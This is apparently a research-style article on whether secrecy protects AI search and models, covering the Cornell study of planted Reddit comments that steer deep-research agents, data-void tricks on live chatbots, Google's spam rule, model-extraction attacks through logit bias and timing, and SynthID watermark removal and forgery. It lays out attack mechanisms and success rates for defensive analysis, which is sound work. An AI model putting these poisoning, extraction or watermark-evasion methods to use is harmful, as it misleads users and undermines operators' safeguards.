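| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
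| Report mentioned the invention, when the agent had retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report mentioned the invention, all sessions | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text, and *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such attacks, repeats the figure. That range covers only sessions in which the agent retrieved the page. Across all sessions, the success rate was 22% to 37%, which is still high for a single planted sentence.

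Attempts failed at different steps. For questions about weight-loss supplements, almost no user-written page came up repeatedly, and none of the agents retrieved the planted text. OmniThink retrieved it for many other topics but often discarded it, because it keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report. Co-STORM had no such filter and cited the text whenever it retrieved it.

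Even when an agent had retrieved the text, its language model did not always use it in the report. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of these reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues guess that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. In product comparisons, the rate was 14% for Co-STORM and 18% for STORM, perhaps because a user comparing two particular vacuum cleaners has little use for a third.

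Very short texts also did badly. On the Comcast topic, Co-STORM and STORM almost always cited an eight-word text, but the reports mentioned the invention in only 15% to 43% of the sessions where an agent had retrieved the text. With about 21 words, the range was 50% to 100%. Longer pages didn't dilute the effect much. When the agents read full Reddit threads and the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, 18% to 31% of all reports still mentioned the invention, though this test used three pages per topic instead of one.

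After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there. In response, Zhang and colleagues tested 460 questions based on real posts in such groups. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10%, which is still an alarming rate for substances that people swallow or inject. These questions varied more than the original ones, so a single planted page affected the answers to fewer of them.

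Nobody has shown that the Cornell attack works on the leading commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues thought it unethical to publish the false information a test would require, so they only examined what those agents cite. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less vulnerable, unless it reads many such pages without citing them. However, *Security of Deep Research Agents* mentions an earlier study in which forum posts led commercial agents to malicious websites.

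The simulation gave the attacker an important advantage because the researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search logs. Someone attacking a closed agent would have to guess from ordinary search results or use an open-source agent as a substitute. Of the 181 pages that recurred for Co-STORM or STORM, 37 recurred for both, so a substitute would find some of the right pages and miss many. The researchers also didn't account for moderators, who might delete the comment within hours. However, they put the attacker at a disadvantage by always placing their text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

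### Invented facts on the live web

Tests on live engines are more realistic, but usually less controlled. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got chatbots to present him as the champion hot-dog eater among journalists, a title he had made up. It attributes this to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few or no reliable sources. Germain had chosen a contest that nobody else had written about, so there were no competing sources to outrank.

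Berry (2026) describes inventing the word "glimmergraftorium" in *I invented a fake word to prove you can influence AI search answers*. ChatGPT at first told him, correctly, that the word didn't exist. After he published one web page defining it, ChatGPT began to cite his definition. The article, which appeared on the blog of a company in the AI search business, claims that one page can change ChatGPT's answer to "any prompt". This greatly overstates the result, because only his page could match a search for the word. The experiment doesn't show that a new page could change ChatGPT's advice on mortgages, where it would compete with thousands of established pages.

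AI systems don't always accept made-up claims, even in a data void. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test by Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO software. Ahrefs set up a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights, and asked eight AI systems 56 questions. Some of the questions assumed false events, such as a product defect. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40% of them and confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Microsoft's Copilot handled neutral questions but not leading ones. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often didn't treat the brand as real because they couldn't find it in their search results or training data.

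Ahrefs then spread conflicting stories about Xarumei, its invented brand, on other websites. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, almost every system used some of the false details, even though Xarumei's official FAQ denied them. Because the company and its denials were also made up, the test can't show that AI systems choose lies over truth, as Ahrefs concluded. It shows at most that they don't automatically favor a company's own website over other sources, which is often sensible.

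False information can also fill a void by accident. Search Engine Journal describes an AI search answer about a September 2025 "Perspectives" update to Google's ranking that never took place. It suggests that a made-up detail starts in one AI-written article, and other sites that generate articles automatically copy it. A search engine that checks for confirmation then finds several pages that all trace back to the same article.

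Manipulators can produce this effect deliberately. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tests agents with the same false claim in three forms: a bare assertion in a personal or forum post, part of a guide or review, and an official-looking page with ratings, certificates and user feedback. To resist the third form, an agent has to find out where the supporting evidence came from and whether any of it is independent.

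BGR cites Google's statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 were completely new. Many of these will be unusual ways of asking about familiar subjects, so the share of searches that reach a data void is probably much smaller. BGR also cites another Ahrefs study, in which ChatGPT relied on blog posts and online lists for about 67% of its recommendations. Nearly 80% of the cited posts had been updated that year. ChatGPT may prefer recent pages, or writers may update recommendation lists often.

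A failed test doesn't prove that an engine detected the deception, because a false page may fail for the same reasons as an honest one. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that page layout, the way an engine reads a page's code and the limit on how much text a model can take in all affect what the engine uses.

### Weights, habits and gaps

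How much secrecy helps depends on what an attack exploits.

| What the attack exploits | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| One model's exact weights | A string of tokens computed for that model | The weights |
| Features that similar models share | The tokens in *Someone Hid It!* | A substitute model |
| General habits of language models | Added quotations, or commands in a page's text | Some trial and error on any chatbot |
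| Another page's high ranking | The Reddit comments in the Cornell tests | A popular page that anyone can edit |
| Gaps in the web's coverage | The hot-dog title | A subject that nobody else has written about |

Only an attack on a model's exact weights clearly depends on hidden information. Kumar and Lakkaraju carried out such an attack in 2024, computing strings that made a model recommend a particular product. Nestaas and colleagues note that Kumar and Lakkaraju had full access to the model and did not test the method on any commercial search engine. If an operator keeps its weights secret, an attacker has to use strings computed for another model, and Li's results suggest that these often have only a small effect.

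A chatbot's general habits are harder to hide because anyone can observe them, but the operator can change them by switching models, without keeping anything secret. An authoritative tone slightly helped pages when GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in 2023, but it hurt listings when GPT-5 ranked them. The two tests measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but a seller who had followed the older advice would probably have dropped in GPT-5's ranking.

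Hiding the ranking formula does almost nothing to stop people from exploiting topics that few pages cover. If only one page defines a word, every reasonable formula will rank that page first. An engine can protect users better by showing that it found only one source, or by declining to answer, as Gemini did when asked about Xarumei.

The search engine's secret ranking formula still matters when an attacker wants to promote a new page on a crowded subject. Nestaas and colleagues had to name their own domain for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a Reddit thread's existing search position. Few of the experiments involve getting a new page to rank, so they provide little evidence of how well the secret formula works as a barrier.

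### Does random variation stop probing?

Answer engines are much less consistent than ordinary search engines. Search Engine Journal reports that when somebody asks the same question five times, only 20% of the brands appear consistently. So a manipulator who edits a page and sees their product in the next answer can't tell whether the edit put it there.

Repeating the question solves most of this problem. Suppose a manipulator wants the same 95% confidence and 80% power as in the earlier examples. To detect a jump as large as the one on Bing, from 34.0% to 59.4%, they need

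n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.340 × 0.660 + 0.594 × 0.406) / 0.254² ≈ 57

answers before the edit and 57 after it. A rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 answers each time. A script that collected ten answers a minute would need about four and a half hours in total. An operator could make this harder by limiting the number of questions per account, but the variation itself adds only hours. Koningstein's delayed rank changes, by contrast, would have cost a spammer 70 days per test.

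The manipulator also has to wait for the engine to read the edited page. To save time, they can download the pages an engine cites and test different versions on a similar language model. These tests can mislead because models respond differently. Claude's rewrites moved up more than one place with Llama but moved down with GPT-5. Engines may also adapt their answers to each user's history, which an outsider can't reproduce.

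Variation between answers is a bigger problem for honest owners who don't run scripts. If an engine recommends a shop in 30% of its answers, its owner has a 70% chance of not seeing the shop when asking once, and may rewrite a page that was doing fine.

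## Google's ban on manipulating AI answers

In March 2025 Google defined search spam as web content "designed to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems in order to rank highly". That definition did not mention AI, as Gizmodo noted when Google changed it on 15 May 2026. Google now defines spam as techniques rather than content, and lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example.

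Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls this a clarification, meant to show that its spam policies apply to all of Google Search. The change seems to go further than that, because the old definition was about getting content to rank highly, which a seller who adds a comment to a popular Reddit thread hasn't done. The new wording covers that seller, as well as failed attempts at manipulation.

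The rule depends on intent, so its limits are hard to see. In a guide published the same day, Google tells site owners that making a separate page for every way people might phrase a search breaks its rules if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. Google is milder about "inauthentic mentions" of a product on other sites, calling them less helpful than they might seem. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) later listed a stronger warning from Google about manipulating mentions. Google also says owners don't need to rewrite pages for AI systems, but it doesn't forbid doing so. Adding genuine quotations to a page, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, therefore probably breaks no rule.

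A Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint describes a harder case. The marketing firm First Page Sage writes what it calls a "brand authority statement" about a client, such as "highest-rated for sciatica" for a hot tub, and places it on at least ten websites, most of them owned by its other clients. The new wording seems to prohibit this if the praise has no basis and is meant to influence answers in Google Search. It doesn't apply to statements meant to influence ChatGPT, but Google reads the same pages and can't easily tell which system the firm was targeting.

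### Spam updates since June

Google runs its spam detection continuously and calls its occasional notable improvements spam updates. The first one after the rule change ran from 24 to 26 June 2026. Search Engine Journal reported that it enforced the new rule along with Google's other spam policies. But *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) quotes Google as calling it "a normal spam update", and Google announced no new policies with it, according to *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (Search Engine Journal, 2026). Google also hadn't indicated how it would detect manipulated AI answers, so an outsider can't tell whether any site lost its place in June for manipulating them.

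The same problem applies to the later updates. One began on 18 August, and *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays reports that it targeted mass-produced AI text, which is a different offence from steering an AI answer. Another began on 24 September and was expected to take up to two weeks, according to *Google’s New Spam Update to Shake Up Search Rankings Worldwide* (Daily Pakistan, 2026). It ended in October. Including one in March, there were four spam updates in 2026, compared with one in all of 2025.

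The most direct evidence of an effect on AI answers comes from Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*, whose author helps companies recover from Google's penalties. The author's own research suggests that "self-promotional listicles", in which a company ranks its own product among the best in its field, have lost influence in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with Google's search results. This is plausible, but a change in how Google's AI model chooses sources could also explain the drop.

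### What a penalised owner is told

A site owner learns much more about a penalty if a person at Google imposed it than if a program did. Google calls the first kind a manual action and reports it in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. According to Google's *Manual Actions report*, the owner sees the type of violation, a short description and patterns of affected pages, and must fix every affected page before asking for a review. Google advises owners whose sites drop after a spam update to read the spam policies and check that they comply. Any recovery may take months.

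Even site owners who receive a manual action may not know what caused it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (2026) reports the impression of search consultant Marie Haynes, who said in October 2026 that requests for help with manual actions had gone from essentially none to several a week, mostly from long-standing businesses. The article also cites recent posts from Google's help forum. One owner had cleaned up more than 6,000 addresses and still had three review requests rejected. Another wanted to know the reason for the penalty.

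The article also reproduces a consultant's list of 15 kinds of manual action, none of which concerns AI answers. The list is partial, but it suggests that a site owner who tried to manipulate an AI answer might receive a notice about "thin content" or "major spam problems" and fix the wrong thing.

Google does offer some site owners a fuller explanation. In August it changed how it enforces its site reputation policy in the European Economic Area. The policy covers outside content placed on a site to benefit from its good ranking, such as casino advertising on a medical site. Google promises European owners who object to a decision under this policy a quick reply with more detail about the reasons, and eligible owners can take the dispute to mediation. The promise covers only this policy, but it suggests that Google can explain some decisions more fully without revealing too much to spammers.

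Penalising a website is also a poor response to a stranger's comment there. Google acknowledges in its policies that site owners are often unaware of spam posted by users. Demoting Reddit because of one comment would also hide a lot of honest advice. Penalising the company that the comment praises would be worse, because rivals could plant fake praise and then report it to get the company punished. Google announced in April that it may use spam reports from the public as grounds for manual action. Groups on Twitter could similarly lower an account's reputation by blocking it together.

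### What AI answers inherit from search

Google's AI features rely on the same hidden ranking as its ordinary results. Google describes these features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems" and says they also depend on the systems that block spam. The AI model generates searches from a user's question, a step Google calls "query fan-out", and the ranking systems find the pages for each search.

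The Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot, also draws on search. In testimony that the US Department of Justice used as an exhibit in the antitrust case, Elizabeth Reid agreed that Gemini relies on "a subset of a Google Search ranking" through a system called FastSearch. It isn't clear from her quoted testimony whether that subset includes the spam demotions. If it does, a site demoted in search would also become less likely to appear in Gemini's answers, even though Google's new wording, read literally, covers only AI responses in Google Search and not the app.

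The protection AI answers get from search does little against text added to a page that already ranks well, because the ranking formula mainly scores pages and sites, while the language model processes individual sentences.

OpenAI has less of its own search history to draw on. It told the Journal's columnist that ChatGPT uses an in-house index, outside search technology such as Microsoft's Bing, and licensed data providers. According to court filings cited in the column, OpenAI also buys search results scraped from Google. If so, ChatGPT benefits from secret ranking formulas that OpenAI can't inspect, and is subject to their weaknesses. Michael Schechter, a Bing executive, testified that Microsoft's Copilot might struggle with a question about nearby pizza restaurants if Bing received few local searches, because "we're only as good as the data that Bing has".

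OpenAI also says it takes steps to detect, disrupt and expose sources that have low credibility or that it suspects of covert influence. Mint's column gives no details of how OpenAI does this. The description fits a propaganda site better than a hot-tub company that gets its friends to praise it. Site owners can't tell from it what to avoid, whereas they can read Google's rule, though it is vague in places.

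Both companies may be most vulnerable on unusual questions. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI believed slightly more than half of what users want from ChatGPT relies on "long-tail queries", meaning uncommon ones. When such a question falls into a data void, there are few sources to rank or check for credibility.

### Five parts an operator could hide or vary

Besides publishing rules, an operator could make it harder to predict how its engine chooses sources. The Cornell researchers and the others who attacked answer engines didn't compare an open engine with a secret one, so the likely benefits of secrecy are inferred rather than measured.

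Source weights determine how much an engine trusts a newspaper compared with a forum, for example. Hiding them makes it harder for a manipulator to decide where to plant a claim. But outsiders can count how often the engine cites each source. Search Engine Journal's *Spam Update, Generative UI In AIOs, Reddit Drop* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% in late July and early August to 0.52% in mid-August. At the confidence and power used in the earlier examples, about 300 independent citations from each period are enough to detect a drop that large, though the counts don't explain it. The first part of the fall coincided with a rise in ChatGPT's background searches of specific sites, and the rest had no known cause.

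Hidden weights can also conceal favouritism. The research company SE Ranking found that up to roughly a fifth of the citations in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, pointed to Google's own properties. Outsiders who can't see the weights have no good way to tell whether those were the best sources. Google lets searchers choose "preferred sources", which can carry a badge in AI answers. The badge gives users some information about a source without giving spammers a general rule to exploit, because users choose different sources.

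Hiding spam scores would slow down someone who wants to test drafts or pick a trusted site to hack, as Reid warned the court. It does less to stop manipulative comments, because a comment on a clean site may benefit from the site's low spam score unless the engine scores each comment separately. A manipulator can also probe the filter by publishing several versions of a page and checking which ones appear. Search Console now reports how a site's pages perform in Google's AI features, so the manipulator can do some of this checking without the automated queries that Google's spam policies prohibit. The report also helps honest site owners, who might otherwise not notice that a spam filter has wrongly removed their pages from AI answers.

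Generating sub-queries unpredictably would mainly hurt people who write a page for each expected search, and would do little against an attack like the Cornell one. The three agents in that study already generated searches that Zhang and colleagues couldn't know in advance, but the same Reddit threads kept coming up. STORM retrieved the planted text in 76% of sessions when the researchers put it on one page, and in 90% when they put it throughout a subreddit or similar section of a site. A manipulator can look for pages that keep coming up by running similar questions through an ordinary search engine. More unusual searches might find a wider range of pages, but some would be worse searches and give users worse answers. If the operator also hid the searches, users would lose one way to check how the engine reached its answer.

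An engine could also choose at random among sources that it considers equally good. Suppose 20 pages are good enough to answer a question and the engine reads five. If it always reads the same five, a manipulator who can edit one of them reaches everyone who asks. If it draws five at random for each answer, that page reaches only a quarter of them. Planting the claim on four of the 20 pages would raise the figure to

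1 − C(16,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 4,368/15,504 ≈ 72%

where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five pages from n.

The lottery takes away the advantage of knowing which pages the engine reads. A manipulator who picks one of the 20 blindly reaches a quarter of users on average, with or without the lottery. Probing remains easy, since any particular page would appear in at least one of 16 answers with 99% probability if the engine cites everything it reads. But two people who ask the same question about a medicine may get different advice. Answers also get worse if the 20 pages aren't really equally good. And a user who complains can't reproduce the answer unless the operator has kept a record of the draw.

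The last possibility is to delay using new text. Suppose moderators delete half of the remaining planted comments each week, and the engine uses a comment only if it is still there after a waiting period. About 91% of planted comments would get through a one-day wait, compared with about 5% for a 30-day wait. Real moderators would probably miss the most natural-sounding comments however long the engine waited, so the benefit would be smaller. A manipulator can measure the delay by putting an invented word on a page and asking the engine about it every day, though a random delay would take more pages and more time to measure. Waiting also delays honest news. A warning about a contaminated food supplement is most useful on the day somebody posts it, so an operator would need exceptions for urgent information, and manipulators would try to qualify for them.

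Delay seems the most promising of the five against planted comments, because it gives someone else time to remove them. Random selection helps too, as long as there are many good sources and they don't all repeat the same claim.

### Three defences tested at Cornell

Zhang and colleagues also examined three defences that don't depend on secrecy. According to Search Engine Journal, none of them stopped the attack without making the results worse for users, but the paper's own results are more mixed.

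The simplest defence was to block eight websites where users write the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The researchers ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without the block. The block stopped attacks through those sites, but Co-STORM didn't search for replacements and used fewer sources.

| | All sources | User-written sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
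| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words per report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |

The loss of quality was tiny, even though Zhang and colleagues claim that blocking degrades the reports. They explain that their measures aren't very sensitive to where information comes from. A language model scored the quality, and it may have given more weight to how well a report was written than to whether a real customer had managed to cancel a Comcast subscription. People who had the problem might have noticed a bigger difference. Blocking also misses smaller forums and hacked sites, and the researchers tested it on only one agent.

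Zhang and colleagues' second defence was to screen text before the agent used it. Asking a language model to check every snippet from a user-written site would increase the agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They calculated only these increases and didn't test how well the model would recognise planted text. Its mistakes could matter more than the extra calls. If one in 1,000 snippets were planted, and a screen caught 90% of those but wrongly rejected 5% of the honest ones, then out of 100,000 snippets it would catch 90 planted ones and reject 4,995 honest ones.

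They did test a filter that needs less computation, based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Some older attacks used near-gibberish, which has high perplexity. The planted recommendations were slightly more predictable than ordinary forum posts, presumably because a language model had written them. A filter that removed unpredictable text would therefore tend to reject real people's posts and keep the advertisement. Looking for unusually predictable text doesn't work well either. Given one planted and one ordinary snippet, the best of three measures of predictability would pick out the planted one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

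For the third defence, the researchers measured how close in meaning a finished manipulated report was to a clean report on the same question, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages for the three agents ranged from 0.86 to 0.89. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80, so the manipulated reports didn't stand out. This comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have made a better baseline. In practice, an operator wouldn't have a report it knew to be clean to compare against.

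This test measured similarity and didn't check whether claims were true. An operator could instead look up each recommended company in a business register or on a map, which would probably have caught the study's invented restaurant, Sol Azteca. That lookup wouldn't catch a real restaurant with terrible food whose owner had planted the same sentence.

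## Hidden internals and secret keys in AI models

The Cornell researchers tried to protect a model by checking the text it reads. Operators also hide parts of the model itself, such as its weights, its size or a secret key that influences its word choices. Researchers can test this kind of secrecy more directly than a search engine's, because someone can usually check an attacker's findings against the real model.

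### Classifiers without useful gradients

An image classifier assigns labels such as "cat" or "lorry" to pictures. A change too small for a person to notice can make it choose the wrong label, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. To find one, an attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then adjusts every pixel slightly to increase the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

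Some defenders therefore built classifiers whose gradients were useless to attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes one that replaced each pixel's brightness, a number between 0 and 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attacker doesn't learn whether to raise or lower it. But raising it to 0.71 adds a seventh 1, and enough changes like that can still alter the label.

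To get around this, Athalye and colleagues treated the steps as a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. The resulting directions were slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. The defence's inventors had reported 50% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut that to 0% without changing any pixel by more than 0.031, or 8 of 256 brightness levels.

Other defences relied on randomness. One resized and padded each picture by random amounts, and its inventors thought an attack covering many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, much as a spammer can average over noisy rankings, and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third type of defence processed each picture with such a long calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. One of these,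 PixelDefend, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack, but its accuracy turned out to be 9%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose inventors claimed they could withstand attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those failed completely and the other failed partly, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time. The remaining two trained the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. Their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%, but the researchers couldn't disprove the inventors' claims.

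### Attacks designed for one defence

Failed attacks misled the inventors because an attack can fail either when no small change fools the classifier or when such a change exists but the attack can't find it. Obfuscated gradients prevent the attack from finding these changes but don't remove them.

To tell these apart, an evaluator needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. One adaptive attack may not be enough. The inventors of the ones-and-zeros method designed one, and reported 80% accuracy when they combined the method with training on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues designed a stronger attack that cut accuracy to 30%. Training on adversarial examples alone gave about 50%, so adding the ones-and-zeros method had made the classifier easier to fool.

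Some warning signs are visible without a new attack. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always be able to fool the classifier, so a success rate below 100% shows that the attack is faulty. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, and attackers who can't see inside the classifier shouldn't do better than those who can.

Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, including a model's weights. But they argue that in a convincing test, the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to query the model. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the weights in place of the key. The comparison is imperfect because a defender can't replace trained weights with random numbers, as they could with a key.

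The same problem has since appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

### Counting a language model's hidden numbers

The image defences were public and the attackers had the weights, but companies that sell access to language models usually keep the weights and even the size of the model secret. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the "competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding such details, which closely match the reasons Udi Manber gave, "competition and abuse".

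Customers can still send prompts and study the answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this access to recover part of several OpenAI models. Before a language model chooses its next token, it reduces the whole prompt to a list of hidden numbers. Its last layer then combines these numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of this list, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

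A small hypothetical model shows why the scores reveal the width. Its vocabulary has four words, and it calculates their scores from two hidden numbers, a and b, as a, b, a + b and a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers (a, b) | Scores for the four words |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Second | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| Third | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5, −1 |

The third row of scores is twice the first plus three times the second. Every new prompt an outsider tries will also produce a mixture of the first two rows, so the model must have two hidden numbers. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent rows stopped growing at 2,048, which matches the model's width, the count of its hidden numbers.

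The rows also show how the last layer turns hidden numbers into scores. But an outsider can't tell whether the model's hidden numbers are a and b or mixtures of them, such as a + b and a − b, because both can produce the same scores. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered the last layer without determining which mixture the model uses.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
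|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that all five widths were correct, but it asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers copied the last layer only for ada and babbage and later deleted the data.

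The last layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing it and no obvious way to reach the layers underneath. But the width, which was supposed to be secret, helps a competitor guess a model's total size.

### Closing the interface

OpenAI showed its customers only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the full list of scores. But customers could add a "logit bias" to any token's score, a feature developers use to encourage or forbid particular words. An outsider could raise the scores of unlikely tokens to bring them into the top five, then work out their original scores a few at a time.

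After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defenses. A company could remove the bias feature, or refuse requests that use it together with probabilities, because combining them makes the attack about ten times cheaper. It could limit the number of biased requests per prompt, but a limit based on the model's width would reveal the width. It could also add fake hidden numbers, which, like Koningstein's transition ranks, give outsiders a false result instead of none. In one test, this made a version of GPT-2 with 768 hidden numbers look as if it had 1,024.

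*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what can still be inferred about a model through a restricted API. The method uses only the probability of the one token the model produces. It repeats thousands of unusual prompts until enough of the same tokens have appeared after every prompt, then estimates the model's width from how their probabilities vary together. On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve.

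Ellis and colleagues also timed the responses. For long prompts, they found that

time ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt and d is the width. They learned β and α from open models, then solved for L. An attacker who overestimates the width by 23% will underestimate the number of layers by about 19%. For models with at least three billion parameters, the estimates of the number of layers and of the total size were off by about 50% on average.

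These estimates are rough and expensive. The method typically used around 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $40,000 at a hypothetical price of $0.10 per million. Estimating the width to within 30% took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini's method would have needed, so the restrictions seem to have worked fairly well. The researchers ran the models themselves, so the timing results may not hold for a commercial service with unknown equipment and many other customers.

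It is less clear how widely companies have adopted these restrictions. Ellis and colleagues say that most commercial providers no longer let customers bias the scores, but *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) says that OpenAI's interface still lets them do this and also gives the probability of the most likely token.

A model can still leak information about its scores if its operator hides all probabilities but lets users add a bias to a token's score. An outsider can raise the bias until the model chooses that token, and the amount required shows how far its score was below the highest one. In theory this reveals only differences between scores, because adding 100 to every score doesn't change the model's choices. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. In a common format, the gaps between neighbouring numbers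 are eight times as wide around 100 as around 10. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) use this rounding to recover the actual scores of two tokens in at most 52 queries, if they know the range the scores fall in. They also found conditions under which an operator can stop this leak by subtracting the highest score from every score before adding the bias.

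Even an interface that returns only text reveals something about a model's size. Ellis and colleagues describe a method, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, that tests a model on obscure facts. Larger models can memorise more of these facts, so comparing the model's score with those of open models of known size gives an estimate of its size. A company could prevent this only by making its model answer fewer questions correctly.

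### A published watermark with a secret key

A model's width is part of its design, whereas the secret in SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-written text, is a key that Google can choose at random. The watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that a reader won't notice but a detector with the key can find. Dathathri, See and colleagues published the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), and Google DeepMind released it as open-source software, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). SynthID-Text therefore follows Kerckhoffs's principle much more closely than any search engine does.

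The model produces each new token in four steps:

1. A program combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a random-looking number called a seed.
2. The seed determines 30 values, each 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The model draws candidate tokens with its usual probabilities, and they compete in pairs through 30 rounds. Each round uses one of the values. The token with the higher value wins, and chance decides ties.
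4. The final winner becomes the next token.

Suppose the model would normally write "cold" 60% of the time and "icy" 40%, and the seed gives "cold" a 0 and "icy" a 1. If the model draws two candidates for a single round, both are "cold" 36% of the time. Otherwise "icy" wins, so its probability rises from 40% to 64%. If the values were reversed, "cold" would win 84% of the time. If both words had the same value, whether 0 or 1, the probabilities would stay at 60% and 40%. These four cases are equally likely, so "cold" still appears (36 + 84 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 60% of the time on average, and the watermark doesn't change either word's overall probability.

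To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the values and takes their average:

score = sum of all the values / (number of rounds × number of tokens)

Ordinary text should score about 0.5. In the one-round example, marked text would score 0.62 on average. An unmarked text with 200 such choices would reach 0.62 by chance about once in 2,400 times. With 50 choices, this would happen about once in 17 times, so short texts are hard to judge. The watermark is also harder to detect when the model has little choice of next token. If the model is 99% sure of the next token, one round raises the average score only from 0.5 to 0.505. The real system's 30 rounds provide more evidence per token, although later rounds add less.

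Dathathri and colleagues tested the watermark on Google's Gemini chatbot by comparing user ratings for about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both slightly in favour of the watermark and neither statistically significant. Google then adopted the watermark in Gemini. These ratings are strong evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm the answers, at least for users who leave ratings, but the test wasn't designed to measure whether anyone could remove or forge the watermark.

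### Removal without the key, forgery with a detector

A student might remove the watermark to pass off AI text as their own, and a forger might add it to a defamatory text to blame Google's model. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses, and Google DeepMind (2024) had already said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". Removal is easier because the watermark depends on the words, which rephrasing changes. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) points out that ordinary edits can remove the watermark, but forging it requires information about it.

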